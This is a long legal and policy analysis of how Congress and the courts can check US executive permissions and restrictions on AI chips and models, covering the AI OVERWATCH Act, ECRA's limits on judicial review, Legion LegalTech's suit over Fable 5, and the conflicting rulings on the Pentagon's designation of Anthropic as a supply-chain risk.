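Chip restrictions have a better chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. The defense bill the Senate passed in 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators still dropped the measure after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

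The AI OVERWATCH Act met similar resistance. When a social media post described the bill as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days, and two of the posts shared the same typo. Khawam reports that several accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did.

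Banks got the bill into the Senate's defense package in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Senators also added two other chip measures to the package. Beijing objected to all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the measures in the final bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that it was the South Carolina Republican's first public sign of support. The package, as Faisal describes it, contains:

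- a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips, and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers (the AI OVERWATCH Act);
- a requirement that Commerce make exporters track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad (the Chip Security Act);
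- restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls (the MATCH Act).

As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and both houses still had to pass it. The text will determine whether the 30-day window includes a fast-track vote or is only a waiting period. Nvidia appears to have softened its position. At a hearing on December 3, Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill and now said it was in favor.

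### Presidential power and foreign commerce

Some opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that it intrudes on the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. Chip exports affect negotiations with China, and a president may want to offer or withhold them as part of a larger agreement. A statutory ban would remove that option, and a public notice can reveal a deal before the two governments have finished it.

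Khawam replies that Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Presidents control exports mainly because Congress passed laws letting them do so, including four comprehensive statutes since 1949 on civilian technology with military uses. Congress can narrow the powers it delegated. It has banned arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, subject to a presidential waiver, and in 1998 it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter rules because of concerns about China.

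The reply is the stronger argument. The satellite law is especially close to the chip bill, since Congress used it to undo an executive decision to relax controls on an advanced technology. The AECA's fifty years without a court defeat are weaker evidence, because no disapproval resolution has ever stopped a sale, so no president has had much reason to challenge one in court. Still, the resolution passes both houses and goes to the president, as *Chadha* requires.

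### A flat ban compared with notice

Suppose the president decides in March 2027 to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to a Chinese cloud company. Under a flat ban, Nvidia cannot make the sale until Congress changes the law. Under a notice system, BIS sends the proposed license to Congress on March 1 and can issue it on March 31. If the president vetoes a disapproval resolution and Congress cannot override the veto, the sale goes ahead.

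A ban therefore protects much better against a determined president. It also leaves the president no individual licenses to award to friends, although companies will lobby over where Congress draws the line. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, favors prohibiting all AI chip exports to China because he thinks no permissive policy can be enforced.

For Khawam, the strongest argument for notice is that technology changes. A ban reflects the threat as lawmakers saw it when they voted, and it can outlast the reasons for it because repeal takes another law. Notice lets officials judge each sale and withdraw a proposal quietly if Congress objects. Khawam would extend the notice system to the most advanced chips, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, but concedes that this depends on the administration accepting oversight. The events of February 2025 make that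 hard to assume. The 18-month period in the defense bill is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the force of a ban for now and makes Congress revisit the question soon.

A ban on releasing frontier models above a fixed level of ability would soon catch ordinary products, because developers improve their models within months. An advance notice requirement would cover the letters to named companies that the Congressional Review Act misses, but the wait would also delay good decisions. If a 30-day wait had applied to Lutnick's exemption of June 26, 2026, the listed organizations would have regained access to Mythos 5 on July 26. In fact, Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30. A workable rule would need a shorter wait, or would let a permission start immediately and expire unless officials justified it to Congress.

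Like the legislative veto, advance notice would not help a company that officials refuse to approve, because the notices under the AECA and the chip bill cover only proposed approvals.

### Hearings, subpoenas and letters

Congress can pressure officials without voting on a particular permission. Committees can call witnesses, subpoena documents and publish what they learn. Whether they do depends heavily on who chairs them. In September 2026, Senate Democrats led by Charles Schumer held a news conference to press Trump on chip controls as he met China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). As the minority, they could not call an official hearing on their own.

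The investigation of Nvidia went further because Republican chairs took it up. It concerns the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based business that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where Warren said that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

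At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also report Huang's disclosure that Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. These contacts do not prove that Nvidia got favorable treatment on licenses, but they give senators something to investigate, and a public license file would probably not have recorded them.

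Getting testimony from the administration took more effort. After Lutnick backed out of an appearance, Scott raised the possibility of a subpoena (ABC News, *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance*, 2026). On December 3 the committee authorized one in case he fails to appear on December 17 (Lotz and Pantazi, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, 2026). Senators want him to explain why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and to say whether Nvidia influenced the federal investigators.

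Congress learned less about the June restriction on Anthropic. House members wrote to Commerce on June 18 with questions about its procedures, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that there had been no interagency review. Commerce withdrew the controls 12 days after the letter, but it was already negotiating with Anthropic, and no public evidence connects the withdrawal to the letter. Letters can put a question on the record, but officials can ignore them unless a committee chair is prepared to follow up with a subpoena.

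### Spending limits and inspectors general

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. A sentence in an appropriations act could bar BIS from using its funds, including salaries, to process licenses for a type of chip or to grant exemptions without published criteria. The president can veto such a bill, but doing so puts funding for the rest of the government at risk.

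In 2016, members of Congress objected to using American military aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16 fighters. The State Department told Pakistan to pay with its own funds, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept in time. Pressure over subsidies would have little effect on AI permissions, which seldom involve them. A ban on using staff time on the permissions would affect them more directly.

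During the Nvidia inquiry, lawmakers raised the possibility of withholding money from Commerce, taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls or removing him from office, according to Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*. These were threats, and the White House said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick. A general cut to Commerce's budget could also leave BIS with fewer people to catch smugglers.

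Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal departments who report both to the department's head and to Congress. They can examine internal records that officials would not give to a reporter or a competitor. An inspector general could check whether Commerce staff applied the same test to the organizations in Annex A and to those left out. The State Department inspector general similarly reviewed the arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but did not publish the report until August 2020, 15 months after Pompeo's emergency declaration.

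Inspectors general cannot reverse a permission, and the president can remove them. In the 2026 disputes over Anthropic and Nvidia, most of what the public learned came from the companies, the press and congressional hearings.

### Both houses from January 2027

When Democrats take control in January, their chairs will decide which hearings to hold and will have the votes to issue subpoenas without Republican help. They could demand the unpublished August framework for reviewing models, the list of partners that officials approved for GPT-5.6, and BIS's records on chip licenses. They will also write the first drafts of spending bills and control whether the House Foreign Affairs Committee reports a resolution against an arms sale.

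Subpoenas to the executive will be slow to enforce. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but the case may take longer than an AI model stays on the market. Private companies find it harder to refuse, so committees may learn more about a secret permission by asking the lab that received it.

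If the chip provisions become law, the chairs and ranking members of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees could try to establish holds on chip licenses like those on arms sales. They would have to persuade BIS to send previews before the formal notice. The Defense Department agreed to do that in 1976, when Congress could cancel a sale without the president's signature. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to block a chip license over a veto.

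## Whether a court can review a permission

A federal court can cancel a permission or a restriction without a vote in Congress, and the president cannot veto its judgment. But it can act only when someone with a legal injury sues. The suit must challenge a decision that courts may review, rely on a law that allows the claim, and begin while a court order can still make a difference.

### Who can sue

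The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. This means the challenged action caused the plaintiff a concrete injury that a court order would probably repair.

A company that officials restrict almost automatically has standing to sue. So does a lab whose license application BIS refuses, because it has lost a sale and has the refusal in writing.

Customers of a restricted company have more to prove. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, lost Fable 5 when Anthropic shut the model off in June 2026. The government could argue that Anthropic chose to cut off its American users. But Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, whom the Commerce Department's letter covered directly. The Supreme Court also helped plaintiffs of this kind in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025)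 by letting fuel producers challenge the approval of California's car emission standards. The standards applied only to carmakers, but they would predictably reduce fuel sales.

A rival's case depends largely on what it objects to. Suppose BIS requires licenses for the models of both Lab A and Lab B, then exempts Lab A by private letter. If Lab B asks for the same exemption and BIS refuses, it can contest that refusal. If Lab B objects only to Lab A's exemption, its injury is stronger competition. Courts have accepted that injury since at least 1970, when the Supreme Court let data-processing firms challenge a ruling that allowed banks to sell the same service.

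A direct competitor can therefore often show standing, but it may not know it has reason to sue. ECRA keeps license applications and related information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. People who simply fear that the permitted model is dangerous usually lack standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors lacked standing to challenge looser rules on an abortion drug they did not prescribe.

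A company that is denied a license therefore has a reason to sue and a written decision to challenge. A company that receives a favor has no reason to sue, and its rivals may never hear of it. Congress, by contrast, has tools that can stop a favor but cannot reverse a refusal.

### Whether the decision is final

Courts normally review an agency's decision only once it is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and the decision must have legal consequences.

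The June 12 letter to Anthropic probably passes this test. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the license requirement "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement took effect at once and had no end date, so the government could only weakly argue that the controls were interim or that Anthropic should have applied for a license before anyone went to court.

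OpenAI received only a request about GPT-5.6, so a court would probably find nothing to review. A plaintiff would have to prove that the request was really a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its political speech. The NRA could point to specific conversations and letters, but a customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have only press reports.

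### What ECRA removes from the courts

The APA normally lets a court set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that review. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" several APA sections, including section 553, on public comment, and sections 701 to 706, on judicial review.

A plaintiff therefore cannot use the APA to argue that Commerce ignored evidence, gave no reasons, or treated two similar labs differently, which are the arguments that would best expose favoritism. If Commerce exempted Lab A, refused Lab B on identical facts, and explained neither decision, an ordinary APA claim would fail.

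The section makes an exception for penalty cases. In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign users, waited for Commerce to charge it, and contested the charge at a hearing. But few executives would take that risk, because ECRA sets criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who violate it willfully.

The exclusion predates ECRA. An older National Academies study noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control statute to exempt Commerce from the APA's review provisions. The 1979 act also let applicants appeal a license denial within the department, but made the secretary's written decision on the appeal final and "not subject to judicial review". Congress left that sentence out of ECRA. The 2018 law removed the usual means of review but did not expressly bar all court claims about a license.

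Commerce's choice of statute therefore affects how much a court can examine. A restriction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or procurement law is not covered by ECRA's exclusion. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to exempt more trade rules from public comment by declaring that cross-border trade is a foreign affairs function, a category the APA excludes from that requirement. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said the courts would decide how far that exemption reaches.

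### Claims that survive

A plaintiff can still argue that officials exceeded the power that Congress gave them, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court described such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged a BIS decision to put it on a trade blacklist over forced labor. The D.C. Circuit let the company make an ultra vires argument despite ECRA's exclusion, but required it to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Under that standard, a plaintiff who merely has the better reading of ECRA will lose. The company lost its bid for an injunction.

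Constitutional claims also survive, because courts presume that Congress did not mean to bar them unless it said so clearly. For a company that has criticized the government, the most important such claim is retaliation for speech, but the outcome of these cases is uncertain. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

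The evidence of motive for the export restriction is mixed. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction on Anthropic. But Hegseth did not run the department that imposed it. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such an evaluation, especially if the evidence is classified.

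A lab might also claim that officials took away a right without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. This claim requires an existing entitlement, and the hope of getting a license is not one. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what entitlement a lab has in developing a model and when it begins. A lab that had already released its model with official clearance would have a better claim than one still waiting for clearance.

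A free speech claim would face unsettled law. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the State Department because it required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court held that the program's source code was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed, but the full court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably uphold a licensing system for releases with adequate procedural safeguards.

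### Is using a model an "export" or a "release"?

Legion's main statutory argument is that Commerce restricted something that is not an export. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner", and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS calls such a release a deemed export and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

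Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of transaction. If one Canadian engineer uses Fable 5 from Toronto and another uses it from San Francisco, Commerce must argue that Anthropic sent the model to the first and released it to the second. Yet each engineer types a prompt and receives text while the model stays on a server.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls Commerce's position on release "a considerable stretch". Users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau's three advisory opinions on remote access to software support the same conclusion.

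Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If BIS does not treat a whole program in object code as a release, it is hard to see why the program's answers should count as one.

The government's best answer is distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that a foreign lab with enough queries can gain much of what it would get from the weights. The object-code comparison partly answers this, since people can reverse engineer object code too. But distillation may transfer more of a model's value than reverse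 engineering does, and BIS wrote its definitions before anyone could sell access to such a system. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would apply far better to a rival lab's bulk queries than to a lawyer's use of the model to draft a contract.

Rozenshtein considered a different theory, that a model's outputs are the controlled technology. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, since Anthropic plainly gives the model's outputs to the user. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Mayer Brown also notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models help to make.

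A model's weights are the easiest part of it to control. BIS could restrict foreign employees who handle the weights directly, or a company that copied them to a data center abroad, but neither restriction would have reached Anthropic's customers.

The Harvard essay describes the exclusion for published software as a plausible defense for Anthropic because so many people used Fable 5. On its own, that defense is weak because Anthropic never handed out copies, but it is more useful against the government's own theory. If giving people access to a model releases it, then offering access to the whole public looks much like publishing it. This argument could not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations.

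#### The procedure in ECRA

A less technical argument may better suit the demanding ultra vires test. The letter cites ECRA's section on emerging technologies, which covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. ECRA itself requires this process, so excluding the APA does not remove the requirement.

Commerce skipped interagency review before the letter, and Kessler says the law did not require it. The department could point out that in 2018 it asked for public comment on AI as a possible emerging technology, or it could rely on its other ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. But the second ground is hard to reconcile with a worldwide license requirement.

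Commerce has the weaker argument in the debate over "export". It would probably lose a suit under the APA, but it could still win under the ultra vires test because no court has ruled on remote access to a model and ECRA does not mention it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the question for future cases.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, 2026, eleven days after the letter. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. The complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to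 cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued.

The APA claim faces an obstacle because ECRA excludes functions "exercised under" it from APA review. Legion could respond that a directive outside ECRA's limits is not such a function, but the court would still have to decide what the statute allows.

Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, but Legion's claim addresses it in case the government falls back on that law. IEEPA covers many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable 5 and its outputs qualify. The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the directive than the export regulations.

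Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued. Under the court's local rules, the government normally has seven days to oppose a motion for a preliminary injunction, so even if Legion had filed one the day it sued, the government's response would have been due as the models returned. The press has reported no ruling in the case since then.

The withdrawal probably made Legion's case moot. A case becomes moot when the court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief, and Legion had asked the court to cancel a directive that Commerce had now lifted. The government regularly makes this argument. In an unrelated filing, the U.S. government (2026) contended that ruling on abstract issues is especially inappropriate once challengers have received the relief they requested.

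Legion has a serious reply under the voluntary cessation doctrine, which says that a defendant's decision to stop the challenged conduct does not end a case unless the defendant shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his placement on the No Fly List, and the government then removed him and argued that his case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if he did the same things again.

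Commerce has given no such assurance about AI models. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26, he reserved the "right to reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He did not give up that right when he withdrew the controls four days later.

The government could answer that the letter dealt with a specific jailbreak, that Anthropic has since made commitments to Commerce, and that nobody knows whether Commerce will restrict Fable 5 again. Recent rulings in Washington partly support this argument. The D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed a challenge to a Defense Department policy on citizenship for military recruits after the department rescinded the policy, because the department had not replaced it and there was no sign that it was avoiding review.

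In that case the D.C. Circuit also threw out the lower court's judgment. It had done the same in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), a gun maker's dispute over export licenses. If Legion had won quickly and Commerce had then withdrawn the letter during an appeal, Legion's victory might no longer have counted as precedent. An agency that restricts a model for a few weeks at a time can therefore keep relying on its legal theory without ever defending it before a higher court.

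### Recent Supreme Court rulings on vague powers

Congress often gives agencies power in broad terms such as "essential to national security". In the past three years, the Supreme Court has changed how courts treat such terms, and the change partly helps challengers.

Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. That rule may not apply to Commerce's view that remote access is an export, because the ruling rested on section 706 of the APA, which ECRA excludes. Under the ultra vires test, judges also decide whether Commerce was plainly wrong, not whether its reading was best. *Loper Bright* will matter more for a future AI statute that keeps APA review. Even then, Congress can expressly give an agency discretion,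 as it does when it lets officials impose "appropriate" conditions.

The Court still allows deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations. "Release" is a term in BIS's regulations, so Commerce could ask for that deference. But *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limits it to regulations that are genuinely ambiguous, and courts usually refuse it when an agency surprises people who relied on its earlier view. The three advisory opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

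In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission unlimited power to charge phone companies for a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three because Congress had stated a general policy and set boundaries. ECRA lists its policy goals in some detail, so a claim that it delegates too much power would almost certainly fail. After this ruling, courts are also unlikely to force Congress to write criteria for exemptions, and they would probably accept a law that let a secretary exempt whichever labs serve "the national interest".

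Courts are stricter when a president claims a very large power from old, general statutory language. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. A president who used IEEPA to license all frontier models inside the United States would face the same objections. An export restriction would be easier to defend because IEEPA and ECRA both explicitly cover exports.

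The case also shows that even urgent litigation is slow. The plaintiffs sued in April 2025, and the Court ruled ten months later, in February 2026. That is fast for the Supreme Court, but labs now replace their leading models in less time.

### What a court may order

Suppose Lab B sues over BIS's refusal to exempt its model and wins. The judge would normally tell BIS to reconsider, because Congress gave the decision to the bureau, and BIS could refuse again for a better reason. If Lab B instead successfully challenges Lab A's exemption, the judge can cancel it, which puts Lab A back under the restriction but still leaves Lab B without an exemption. Neither result compensates Lab B for the months of sales it lost, since ECRA provides no damages for a wrong decision.

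*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits how many people an order can help. The Court held that judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, and that an injunction should be no broader than the plaintiff needs. If Legion had won an injunction, the judge could have barred Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion's Canadian developers. Anthropic's other customers might have remained cut off, and Anthropic, which was not a party, would have had to decide whether to turn on the model for Legion alone.

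The Court left two ways to get wider relief. One is a class action, in which Legion would sue on behalf of all Fable 5 customers in its position. The other is vacatur, where a court cancels an agency action for everyone under section 706 of the APA. The justices did not decide whether section 706 allows this, and ECRA excludes the section anyway. The class action is therefore more realistic in an export case, though a court would first have to approve the class.

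A restriction addressed to one company is a partial exception. If Anthropic itself had sued and won, an injunction protecting it would have restored the models for all its customers.

### Why companies may not sue

Anthropic neither sued over the June 12 letter nor joined Legion's case. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. Lutnick gave Anthropic partial relief three days after Legion filed its complaint.

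Talking to Commerce was a sensible choice. Anthropic got its models back sooner than it could have expected from a court. A lawsuit would also have risked delaying its next model, because even a lab that wins in court has to ask the same officials for its next permission.

Anthropic's suits over the Pentagon's designation show that a company dependent on the government will sometimes sue it. But Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business by then, so it had less at stake. A company that officials treat well has more at stake and no reason to complain about a process that helps it. Its competitors may be waiting for approvals of their own, which would give them a reason not to sue either.

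The parties most willing to sue are therefore likely to be customers, foreign companies and individuals such as Bernstein, who have less to fear from the agency but also know less about its decision. Legion had to build its case on a letter that became public only because someone gave it to the press.

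## Two courts on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic did not sue over the export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but three months earlier it had sued the Defense Department twice for designating it a supply-chain risk, and the two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal district judge in San Francisco held one designation illegal. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, which the department had made at the same time and for largely the same reasons under a different statute. ECRA shields export letters from most court review, but the procurement laws required Pentagon officials to write down their findings and give notice of them, so the judges had more to examine.

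### Two limits on military use

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

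In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

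In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. Judge Rita Lin observed in a March ruling that the government had never before applied the label to an American company (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

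Anthropic filed both suits on March 9. It needed two because Congress gave the statutes different routes to court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the source of section 4713, lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other designation and the two social media orders in the district court.

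| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach of the exclusion | Procurements involving national security systems | In this case, all Pentagon work, including subcontracts |
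| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memorandum is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

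Anthropic's staff testified that this was technically impossible because a deployed Claude model does not change and the company cannot reach it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

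#### Retaliation and due process

Under the retaliation test that courts in California use, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin found the motive in officials' own words. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was exploiting the negotiations for publicity and acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed because officials had accepted the same limits for two years. The government's lawyers had also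 argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed, so signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

The government's other conduct also didn't fit its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Starting in April, several agencies discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work or began doing so.

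The due process claim concerned notice. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but Lin held that a company has a right to compete for one on equal terms. The government had taken that right away while damaging Anthropic's reputation, and had shown no emergency that justified acting before hearing from the company. Lin relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier for Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. In her view, an earlier hearing could have changed the result because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about deployed models.

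#### The statute, the errors and the relief

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the law to stop covert attacks by adversaries, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation. She reasoned that the definition would impose no limit if a supplier could become an adversary by being stubborn.

The department also skipped steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell congressional committees which measures the department considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that stated that conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. The government argued that any such errors were harmless. Lin answered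 that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though he had never withdrawn that order.

Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had no legal power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin ruled that a president who exceeds the authority a statute gives him does not automatically violate the Constitution, and she noted that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She still barred agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory.

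Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the actions were unlawful, cancellation of the designation and of Hegseth's order, and a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. The department could still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit's order in April

Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while that case continued. A three-judge panel refused on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges considering such a request weigh the applicant's chance of winning and the harm that granting or denying it would do to each side and to the public. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them for later, and based its decision only on the harms.

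The judges accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could not recover. They also noted Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and signs that the publicity had helped the company. They saw no evidence that the designation had stopped Anthropic from speaking. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the effect of a suspension, which would have forced the military to keep relying on an unwanted supplier during an active conflict.

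Anthropic gave Lin a larger estimate of its losses. If all the sanctions took effect, it expected to lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The estimate included the effects of Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which Lin had already blocked by April. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's own exclusion.

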